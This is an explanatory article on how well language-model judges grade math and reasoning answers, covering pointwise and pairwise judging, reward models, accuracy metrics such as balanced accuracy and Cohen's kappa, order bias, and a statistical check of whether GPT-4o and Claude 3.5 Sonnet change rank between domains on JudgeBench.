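# Choosing a judge model by task domain: how well language models grade math answers and reasoning answers

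## What a judge model does, and what "math" and "reasoning" mean in tests of judges

A judge is a language model that grades answers. It receives a question, an answer from a solver (another model or a person) and an instruction such as "decide whether this answer is correct". It replies with a verdict, a score or a choice between several answers. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. Some papers call the judge a verifier.

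Researchers turned to judge models because the alternatives were crude or expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong answer with similar wording can outscore a correct one worded differently. People grade better, but they are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes on hard problems. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench*, a test of judges on difficult questions, that hired annotators may favor the longer or more plausible answer over the correct one.

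A judge's accuracy depends on the kind of question, so many tests of judges report accuracy by domain, or class of task. "Math" and "reasoning" are common domain names.

### Two items with a wrong answer each

Suppose a solver is asked for the positive solution of x² − 5x − 14 = 0. It factors the left side as (x − 2)(x + 7) and answers 2. The correct factors are (x + 2)(x − 7), so the answer should be 7. A judge can catch the error by substituting 2 for x, which gives 4 − 10 − 14 = −20 instead of zero. It doesn't need to find the mistake in the factoring or solve the equation itself.

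The next example is a seating puzzle. Ines, Omar, Ruth and Tomas sit in a row of four chairs, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Ines sits directly to the left of Omar. Ruth sits at neither end. Tomas sits somewhere to the right of Ruth. Who sits in chair 3? The solver answers "Ines".

Here the judge is given only a name, but the clues concern all four people, so it has to fill the other chairs itself. If Ines is in chair 3, Omar is in chair 4. Ruth cannot sit at an end, so she must be in chair 2. That leaves chair 1 for Tomas, which puts him to the left of Ruth and breaks the last clue. The right order is Ines, Omar, Ruth, Tomas, so the correct answer is Ruth. Because the solver's seating satisfies every other clue, a judge that stops before checking the last one will accept the wrong answer.

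Real test items look much the same. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of regularly renewed questions, includes a puzzle about three people in a line, each with a food, a nationality and a hobby. The required answer is one person's hobby, in a single word.

### Ways of putting the question to a judge

In pointwise judging, the judge gets one answer and grades it: given "2" for the equation, it should reply "incorrect". In pairwise judging, it gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one, so given "2" and "7", it should pick 7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones, since the judge can compare each answer with the other, but are also more affected by surface traits such as length and tone. Pointwise scoring is easier to fool with answers written for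 that purpose. Pairwise judging can also require many more verdicts. Because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a full ranking may need a comparison of every pair, which means 120 comparisons for 16 answers, while pointwise judging needs 16 verdicts.

A second choice is whether to tell the judge the correct answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls judging "reference-based" if the judge sees a known correct answer along with the question and the response, and "reference-free" if it sees only the question and the response. In the seating puzzle, a judge whose prompt includes "correct answer: Ruth" only has to compare two names, while a judge without it has to work through the clues. Most of the judges tested lost between 5 and 19 percentage points of accuracy without the reference. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 95.8% to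 78.9%. A judge can still make mistakes with a reference, for instance when a response lists the right values in a different order.

Reward models are close relatives of judges. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. People look at pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a copy of a language model to give each answer a number r, such that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 comes out as

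P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If a reward model gives "7" a score of 1.5 and "2" a score of −0.5, it predicts that people will prefer "7" about 88% of the time. A typical reward model scores each answer separately and writes no explanation. To compare it with pairwise judges, Tan and colleagues count the higher-scoring answer as its preferred answer.

### What the wrong judge costs

Judge models are mainly used to score other models on benchmarks, choose the best of several answers, and supply the reward in training. A bad choice of judge causes different problems in each use.

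On a benchmark, the judge's errors affect the solver's score, and their direction matters as much as their number. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that, at default settings, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, graded with 96.7% accuracy and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with 96.5%. However, 86% of GLM-5.3's 59 errors were lenient, against 54% of Haiku's 63. GLM-5.3 therefore made 51 errors in the solver's favor and 8 against it, while Haiku made 34 and 29. The error counts and accuracies imply a set of roughly 1,800 answers. If each error marks a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, GLM-5.3 inflates the overall score by about 2.4 percentage points and Haiku by 0.3. Someone who compares two solvers using a different judge for each could easily mistake that gap for a difference in skill. On ambiguous answers, the two judges' accuracy was only 60%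 and 70%.

When a judge picks among several attempts, a poor judge mostly wastes computation. Suppose a solver tries the seating puzzle 16 times and gives the correct answer, "Ruth", in ten of them. A random pick is right 62.5% of the time, and a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones does no better, so the extra solver runs and the judge's own runs are wasted. Tests of judges can help predict this. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's average score on their benchmark and the average result after its selections. A strong judge may also be a waste of money. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had judges filter out answers they judged wrong. With strong solvers, and on very easy or very hard problems, they found cases where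 GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, helped no more than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

A judge's errors do the most lasting damage in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, the judge rewards some of them, and training makes answers of the rewarded kind more likely. A judge that keeps accepting "Ines" therefore trains the solver to skip the last clue. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on math problems with judges of different quality. The model clearly improved with judges that had scored well on the researchers' benchmark, while weaker judges could leave it worse than before. But a high score doesn't guarantee improvement. Malik and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 17 reward models, and those built on a different base model from the one being trained often failed to improve it, even when their benchmark scores were near the top.

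### What the two labels cover

Each team that builds a test sorts existing question sets under its own headings, so "math" and "reasoning" can mean different things in different tests.

Tan and colleagues took JudgeBench's math and reasoning questions from LiveBench. They used math questions from high-school competitions and from a program that generates hard exercises, but left out LiveBench's olympiad questions. The reasoning questions are logic puzzles of three kinds: seating-style "zebra" puzzles, which might also be classed as math; questions about the intersections of shapes; and a harder version of Web of Lies, a true-or-false deduction task from Big-Bench Hard, an older collection of difficult tasks.

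Other teams use "reasoning" differently. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a test of 16 small judges, uses "general reasoning" for three sets that have little to do with formal deduction. HellaSwag involves picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, WinoGrande involves working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA consists of questions to which people often believe a false answer. Zhou and colleagues use the term for two sets that test logical reading, ReClor (arguments in short passages) and FOLIO (formal logic in plain English), and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) also uses GPQA, but puts it in a domain called "science/commonsense reasoning".

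| Test | Math | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Competition problems, generated exercises | Logic puzzles |
| Laddha and colleagues | GSM8K, GSM-Plus, MATH (school to competition level) | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA; school science is a separate domain |
| Zhou and colleagues | Eight sets, from school problems to olympiads | ReClor, FOLIO, GPQA Diamond |
| Bi and colleagues | GSM8K, GSM-Plus, MATH, OmniMATH | ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA |
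| Yan and colleagues | Mathematical reasoning | Two domains, "general" and "logical" |
| Lambert and colleagues | No separate domain | Math solutions and computer code |
| Malik and colleagues | Math together with physics and chemistry | No such domain |

The RewardBench entry is the easiest to misread because half of its "reasoning" score comes from math and half from finding the bug in a program, with no logic puzzles. In 2024 the leading reward model in Lambert and colleagues' table scored 97.3% on it. The best of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs scored 69.4%. Both numbers are accuracies on "reasoning", and random guessing would score 50% on either test. Part of the gap may come from contamination, since Tan and colleagues suspect that many reward models had trained on the math data in RewardBench, but the tasks are also different. The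 confusion over "reasoning" persists, since *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) still uses JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 side by side as standard tests.

Judges can score very differently on tasks that one team groups under the same label. In Laddha and colleagues' results, the top judges reached only 76 to 80% on HellaSwag, while a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 94.6% on WinoGrande when it could reason before giving its verdict, so an average over the two tasks doesn't show how well judges do on either. "Math" can also cover different tasks. It usually means problems with a final answer that a program can check, but *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses it for marking people's written solutions, where every judge had a severe misjudgment rate of at least 26%.

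The label can also change what a judge does. *J-Zero* (2026) includes a prompt that has the judge sort each question into math, code, explanation, advice, writing or "other" before comparing two answers. For math, the prompt instructs the judge to work out the answer and check it. The prompt has no category for reasoning, so the seating puzzle would presumably go in "other", where the criteria are instruction-following, accuracy and overall helpfulness, with no instruction to work through the clues.

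A claim such as "model X judges reasoning better than model Y" means little unless we know which tasks were tested. X may be better at spotting bugs, working out what pronouns refer to, or solving seating puzzles, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. The comparison also depends on whether the judge graded one answer or compared two, and whether it had the correct answer for reference.

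### One ranking or two

People commonly assume that one ranking of judges can serve both math and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues note that people often choose a strong frontier model as the judge, on the theory that the best problem solver is also the best grader.

Even without head-to-head tests of judges, there is reason to doubt that the better judge in one domain will be the better judge in another. Models' rankings as solvers can change between domains. In the 2024 results of White and colleagues, an experimental version of Google's Gemini led a GPT-4o release of the same month by about 20 points in math (62.8 to 42.5) but trailed it by about 10 in reasoning (45.8 to 55.7). Those models are now outdated, but in 2026 Laddha and colleagues found uneven results among small judges too. Some lost under 10 points of accuracy between math and general reasoning, while others lost nearly 40.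 With differences that large, a judge could trail another by 25 points on math and still beat it on commonsense questions.

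## How a judge's accuracy in a domain is measured

Researchers test a judge by giving it answers already known to be right or wrong and counting how often its verdicts match the known labels. The score depends on how they determined which answers were right and on what they count. Both often differ between math and reasoning tests, so a gap between a judge's scores in the two domains can come partly from how they were measured.

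### Where the right verdicts come from

For math problems with a short final answer, the verdicts that a judge is measured against usually come from a program that extracts the solver's answer and compares it with a reference answer. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a correct one in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference has "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs on four math datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. They also missed more correct answers from stronger solvers, which succeed on more complex problems. The problem is smaller when answers are simple numbers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with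 a program and with a model as the checker, and found little difference on mostly numerical answers but a large one on more complex mathematical objects.

A matching error can lower a good judge's measured accuracy. If the program rejects a correct answer such as "180 minutes" and the judge accepts it, the judge's correct verdict counts as a false positive. Matching errors can also raise a poor judge's score. Tan and colleagues told their solver to repeat its multiple-choice letter five times, and once it wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", so the program marked a correct answer wrong. A judge comparing that answer with one marked correct could pick the expected answer just by spotting the typo. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check the answers as well, and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. But models also make mistakes as checkers. In examples from *Hybrid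 Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave credit for partly correct sets of solutions.

Logic puzzles may have several valid solutions, so comparing an answer with one stored solution could mark a valid answer wrong. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) instead checked Sudoku grids against the rules of Sudoku. They did the same for 3SAT, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. A rule check still requires finding the solution in the solver's text. Lu and colleagues discarded every output without a final answer in the requested box, so their results only describe how judges perform on answers in that format. When a puzzle asks for a single name, as the seating puzzle does, the check only needs to match that name.

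None of these programs looks at the steps. A solver that guesses "Ruth" gets the same label as one that works through the clues. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such lucky solutions into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a solver "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4, which happens to be right. They then gave stronger models 32 questions on which a small model had only ever reached the right answer by flawed steps. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Those rates are probably well above what ordinary questions would give, because the researchers picked questions that invite the fault. (Some papers, including *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), call such a solution a "false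 positive", which is a different thing from a judge's false positive.)

Whether a judge should accept a lucky guess depends on its instructions, which don't always match the labels used to score it. Lu and colleagues tell the judge to consider whether the reasoning is "sound and logical", but their labels depend only on the final answer. A judge that followed these instructions and rejected a lucky guess would be marked wrong.

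Proofs need expert graders, and experts disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical in 58% of cases and within one point in 85%. Agreement also depends on what the experts are grading. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. A common remedy is to have two experts grade each proof and discuss large differences. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) did this for part of its data, and the experts discussed any marks more than a point apart.

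When a judge is scored against human grades, some of its apparent errors are cases where the human grade is itself open to dispute. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) took 40 proofs on which a panel of three inexpensive judges disagreed with the human grader about pass or fail, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade them without seeing either verdict. Its grade matched the human's on 22 proofs and the panel's on 18.

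### Measures for single answers

Suppose a test has 200 answers, 120 of them correct. The judge accepts 108 of the correct answers (true positives, TP) and rejects the other 12 (false negatives, FN). Of the 80 wrong answers, it accepts 24 (false positives, FP) and rejects 56 (true negatives, TN).

| Measure | Formula | This judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 164/200 = 0.82 |
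| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 108/120 = 0.90 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 56/80 = 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.80 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 108/132 = 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) | 0.62 |
| Verifier gain | Precision − solver's accuracy | 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement, here the accuracy of 0.82, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge accepts 66% of the answers, and 60% of all answers are correct. If it accepted 66% at random, it would be expected to match the labels on 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 53.2% of answers. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

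Kappa can also measure how well people agree with each other, which gives a point of comparison for a judge's kappa. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), people who compared answers with a known correct answer reached an average kappa of 0.80. *IMProofBench*'s graders, who rated overall progress on a proof from 0 to 3, reached 0.40. A judge with a kappa of 0.6 would be well below the first group's level of agreement but above the second's.

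Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain, which estimates how much a judge helps when a solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. In the example, the solver alone is right 60% of the time, while the answers that the judge accepts are right 82% of the time. Lu and colleagues compared the formula with real resampling for 144 pairs of solver and judge. The predictions tracked the actual improvements more closely with ten attempts per problem than with three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

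The formula can overstate the gain because it pools all the problems. If a solver always solves 120 of 200 problems and almost never solves the other 80, a perfect judge would have a precision of 1 and a gain of 0.40. But ten attempts at each hard problem would rarely produce a correct answer for the judge to accept. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by sampling 64 answers to each problem, calculating the share of accepted answers that are correct for each problem, and averaging those shares. If the judge rejects every answer to a problem, they use the solver's unfiltered accuracy instead.

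### Why raw accuracy misleads across domains

If 190 of the 200 answers in an easier domain are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 0.95 without evaluating any of them. The last column below shows how the first judge would do in this easier domain if it still accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones.

| Measure | First judge, 120 of 200 correct | Accepts everything, 190 of 200 correct | First judge, 190 of 200 correct |
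|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| True negative rate | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Verifier gain | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The first judge's accuracy is seven points higher in the easier domain, though its skill is the same in both. Even in the easier domain, it scores below a judge that accepts every answer. Raw accuracy therefore can't be compared between domains with different shares of correct answers. If solvers do better on a test's math questions than on its logic puzzles, a lenient judge will appear better at grading math.

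This effect also appears in real tests. Experts passed 34.1% of the proofs in the main benchmark that Grayzel used and 21.6% in a second one, so a judge that failed every proof would agree with the experts 65.9% of the time on the first and 78.4% on the second. Grayzel instead compares the two benchmarks by kappa, which gives that judge zero on both. But *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that kappa also changes with the share of correct answers. In the table, kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.34 for a judge whose two rates stay the same.

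Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because each of its two parts uses only correct answers or only wrong ones, so the mix doesn't matter. They also give a reason based on how people use judges. If a solver's true accuracy is x, the judge will report

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x),

where FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 − TNR. When two solvers differ by some amount, the judge therefore reports that difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, a quantity known as Youden's J. For the first judge, J is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so two solvers 10 points apart will look 6 points apart. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. The same equation makes it possible to correct a solver's score for the judge's errors.

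Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases of choosing one of three judges to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy. The simulated judges had random error rates, some of them implausible, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real judges. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit a user who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out. It also can't correct for wrong answers being subtler in one domain than in the other. A difference in a judge's accuracy between domains is meaningful only if it is larger than sampling error would produce.

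Another solution is to balance the test itself. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges eight answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where they had enough of both. When a judge ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, they counted this as half an acceptance, equivalent to a coin flip.

### Order bias and chance in pairwise tests

A pairwise test with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair is balanced by design. Its main problem is order bias, because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 for only 23.8%. Newer small judges still have this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for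 Llama3-8B-Instruct.

If the correct answer always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how sensitive judges are to their prompts, always put the correct answer first in its pairwise tasks, and most judges got a meaningless perfect score. The current version shows each pair in both orders and scores each order separately, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 50%.

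Order-consistent accuracy is stricter because it combines the verdicts from both orders into one. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, the judge gets the pair right if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. Two ties count as wrong, and so do contradictory verdicts, so a judge that always answers "A" scores zero.

Judging each pair in both orders changes the chance level. A judge that flips a coin independently in each order picks the correct answer twice 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. If it chooses at random among "A", "B" and "tie", the tie rule raises this to a third. A judge that is consistent but ignores correctness, such as one that always picks the longer answer, would score about 50% if length were unrelated to correctness. A reward model also has a chance level of 50%, because it scores each answer separately and order can't affect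 the scores.

Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline for every kind of judge, which makes some of their 2024 results look worse than they are. They describe GPT-4o with a basic prompt, which scored 50.9%, as no better than random guessing, but independent coin flips would score about 25%. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging, performed much like coin flips, scoring 25.1% and contradicting itself on 59.7% of pairs. PandaLM, another trained judge, scored 13.1%, largely because it called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. A pairwise judge that scores 60% is therefore further above chance than a reward model with the same score.

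A judge contradicts itself when it changes its choice after the two answers swap places. It helps to report these contradictions separately from consistent errors, which swapping the answers doesn't reveal. The larger Skywork judge that Tan and colleagues tested never called a tie. It was right in both orders on 57.4% of pairs and contradicted itself on 18.3%, so it chose the wrong answer both times on the remaining 24.3%.

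However, consistency alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had judges compare texts and essays, found that order bias occurs mostly on pairs of similar quality. Google's small Gemma-3-4B almost never gave the same verdict in both orders on close pairs, but its verdicts on clearer pairs were enough to rank the texts about as well as much more consistent judges did. A judge may therefore have a lower order-consistent accuracy in one domain than in another only because the pairs there are closer in quality.

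### Ranking answers and passing them

Two common measures compare a judge with experts who give marks on a scale. Pass/fail agreement is the share of answers that the judge and the experts put on the same side of a pass mark. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely their rankings of the answers match, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation.

Pass/fail agreement and rank correlation can favor different judges. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 2, 4, 5 and 6 points, and the pass mark is 6. One judge gives them 3, 5, 6 and 7. It ranks the proofs in the same order as the expert, so its rank correlation is 1, but it passes a proof that the expert failed, so its pass/fail agreement is 75%. Another judge gives 5, 1, 3 and 6. Its pass/fail agreement is 100%, but it ranks the failed proofs in the wrong order, so its rank correlation is only 0.4.

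Which of two Grayzel judges did better on 1,000 olympiad proofs also depended on the measure. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' pass/fail decisions 84.2% of the time and Google's Gemma-4-31B 80.1%, but Gemma had the higher rank correlation (0.741 to 0.704). Gemma tends to give marks that are too high, which pushes failed proofs over the pass mark without necessarily changing their order. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B also had higher pass/fail agreement than Anthropic's far more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 (87.5% to 85.5%) but lower rank correlation (0.623 to 0.715). That comparison is weaker evidence because Grayzel found 200 proofs too few to separate the leading judges.

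A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which marks it can give. Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the experts used the whole scale. A judge could therefore grade a proof worth 4 only as a clear fail or a pass. In 32 of the 45 cases where all three inexpensive judges passed a proof that the expert had failed, the expert's mark was 4 or 5.

The judge that ranks answers best can give marks that are far from accurate. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven judges with teaching assistants who had marked student projects out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but on average it marked the projects 41 points lower than the assistants did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, 0.46, but its marks were only 6 points lower on average. Opus would be the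 better choice for finding the strongest projects, but with a pass mark of 50 it would fail many students whom the assistants had passed.

Correlations also look better when researchers average the marks first, because errors on single answers can cancel out. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader marked olympiad proofs by 14 models. Its average mark for each model correlated with the average human mark at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that people check individual grades.

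## Judges that change places between math and reasoning

JudgeBench scores the same judges on math and on reasoning, and some of them rank differently in the two domains. But the samples are small, and the best judge of early 2025 led in both.

To build the test, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked every answer. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a correct answer with a wrong one for each remaining question. For the seating puzzle, one solution in a pair might end in "Ruth" and the other in "Ines". They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Using the same model for both answers also keeps a judge from relying on differences in style. A judge can't rely on length either, since the correct answers average 562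 tokens and the wrong ones 561.

The result is 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. (An appendix gives 46 math pairs, but only 56 brings the total to 350, and no judge could score exactly 75% on 46 pairs.)

The math and reasoning pairs may not be equally hard, since each set comes from questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. If a judge scores 75% in math and 54% in reasoning, the reasoning pairs may just be harder. Comparing two judges avoids this problem because both grade the same pairs. If one leads in math and the other in reasoning, a difference in difficulty alone does not explain it.

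### Results from 2024 and early 2025

The general-purpose models in this table all used the same prompt, which instructs the judge to give its own answer to the question before comparing the two answers. Their scores are order-consistent accuracies, while the Skywork reward model's are plain accuracies.

| Judge (results of 2024 and early 2025) | Math, 56 pairs | Reasoning, 98 pairs | All 350 pairs |
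|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.1% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83.9% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 85.7% | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4% | 82.7% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o scores 9 points higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in math and 12 points lower in reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length before answering, also change places, but each lead is only three pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high effort setting, has the top score in math, reasoning, knowledge and coding, so using it for all four is as accurate as choosing a separate judge for each.

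The two rankings are also similar overall. Tan and colleagues ran 15 judges with this prompt, counting o3-mini once for each of its three effort settings. The Spearman correlation between the judges' math and reasoning scores is 0.88, and 12 of the 105 possible pairs change places. Some of this agreement comes from the judges' wide range of skill, since almost any test would rank o3-mini above the small Claude 3 Haiku. People choosing a judge usually have a few candidates of similar skill, which are more likely to change places.

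Whether two judges change places can also depend on a model's reasoning effort setting. At low effort, o3-mini scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 in math (83.9% to 80.4%) but lower in reasoning (69.4% to 82.7%). At medium effort, o3-mini scores higher in both.

The Skywork reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same overall score across all 350 pairs, even though Skywork is 18 points ahead in math. They also tie in reasoning, with 65 of 98 pairs (66%) each, but a pairwise judge has a lower chance level than a reward model, so Sonnet's reasoning score is further above chance than Skywork's.

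Order-consistent accuracy also understates how well Sonnet would do in some uses. A user who showed each pair once, in a random order, would get the correct pick on half of the pairs where Sonnet contradicts itself. Scored that way, Sonnet would probably lead in reasoning and trail by less than 18 points in math. But the difference in chance levels doesn't explain why Skywork does so much better in math than in reasoning, because Skywork's chance level is 50% in both.

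### Is the reversal between GPT-4o and Sonnet real?

The swap between GPT-4o and Sonnet is the clearest between general-purpose models in the table, so we check whether chance could have produced it. If a judge's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4o in math, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 56), or about 6 points. To get the standard error of a difference between two independent scores, we square their standard errors, add them and take the square root.

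| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 42 of 56 | 37 of 56 | +8.9 points | 8.6 points |
| Reasoning | 53 of 98 | 65 of 98 | −12.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Change in the lead | | | 21.2 points | 11.0 points |

The last row shows that GPT-4o's lead is 21.2 points higher in math than in reasoning. Dividing this difference by its standard error gives z = 1.9. If the true lead were the same in both domains, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

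The judges change places only if GPT-4o is better than Sonnet in math. Even a clearly significant change in the lead between math and reasoning wouldn't prove this, because the lead would also change if Sonnet were much better in reasoning and the two were equally good in math. The evidence that GPT-4o is better in math is a lead of five pairs, and two equally good judges would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. A test would need about 400 math pairs, seven times as many as JudgeBench has, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 9 points.

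The prompt matters about as much as the choice between these two models. With a plainer prompt that asks only for a verdict, GPT-4o got 37 of the 56 math pairs right, the same score Sonnet got with the longer prompt. Tan and colleagues didn't report Sonnet's score with the plainer prompt, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o would still lead with it.

Tan and colleagues checked whether their test was large enough to rank judges, but only for the knowledge category. When they expanded that category from 154 pairs to 770, six models kept the same order, although some scores moved by about 4 points. Chance affects results more in the smaller math and reasoning sets.

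#### Comparing the judges pair by pair

The calculation above treats the two judges' results as independent samples, but both judged the same pairs. If they tend to fail on the same hard pairs, much of the luck cancels out, and a comparison pair by pair would be more precise. Only the pairs on which exactly one judge was right affect the lead. If GPT-4o alone was right on b of n pairs and Sonnet alone on c, the lead is (b − c)/n, and its squared standard error is

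(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n².

If b and c were, for example, 10 and 5 in math and 9 and 21 in reasoning, the standard error of the change in the lead would fall from 11 points to just under 9, and z would rise to 2.4. These numbers are invented, but they fit the published totals. The math lead would still be weak, since 15 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time.

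Judges may share fewer failures than this example assumes. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) compared two ways of using one small judge on 700 JudgeBench verdicts. The judge was right 64.6% of the time when it answered at once and 72.1% when it reasoned first. Both modes were right on 46.4% of the verdicts, close to the 46.6% expected if their failures were unrelated. If GPT-4o's and Sonnet's failures are just as unrelated, comparing the two judges pair by pair would leave z close to 1.9.

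The data for such a comparison may already exist. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining unreliable judges, reuses the JudgeBench verdicts of 32 judges and adds six more. Stanford's AIMS lab also publishes pair-by-pair results for JudgeBench. The lab lists 19 judges but only 2,897 responses, less than half of the 6,650 in a complete table, so two given judges may have judged few of the same pairs. The lab gives no scores by domain.

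#### Picking the most striking pair

The z-value of 1.9 would be stronger evidence if someone had chosen GPT-4o and Sonnet before seeing the results. With 105 pairs of judges, some will appear to change places by luck. GPT-4o and Sonnet are the most convincing of the 12 pairs that appear to change places, because they are the only pair with a gap of more than 6 points in both domains.

If all 15 judges had the same true gap between math and reasoning, the largest z-value among the 105 pairs would still be about 2.5 on average. The Bonferroni correction, a simple adjustment for multiple comparisons, requires a z-value of about 3.5 for 105 pairs, and the reversal's z-value is well below that.

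The same two judges can also be compared on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style. It has a math category but no reasoning category. In a table compiled by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, GPT-4o leads Sonnet in RM-Bench math by 67.5% to 62.6%. This fits the JudgeBench result, but GPT-4o also leads in the other three categories, so its math lead is only weak evidence of a special strength in math.

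### Newer judges on the same pairs

The strongest judges that reason before giving a verdict have overtaken GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both math and reasoning. Their order still differs between the two domains, though often only a few pairs separate them.

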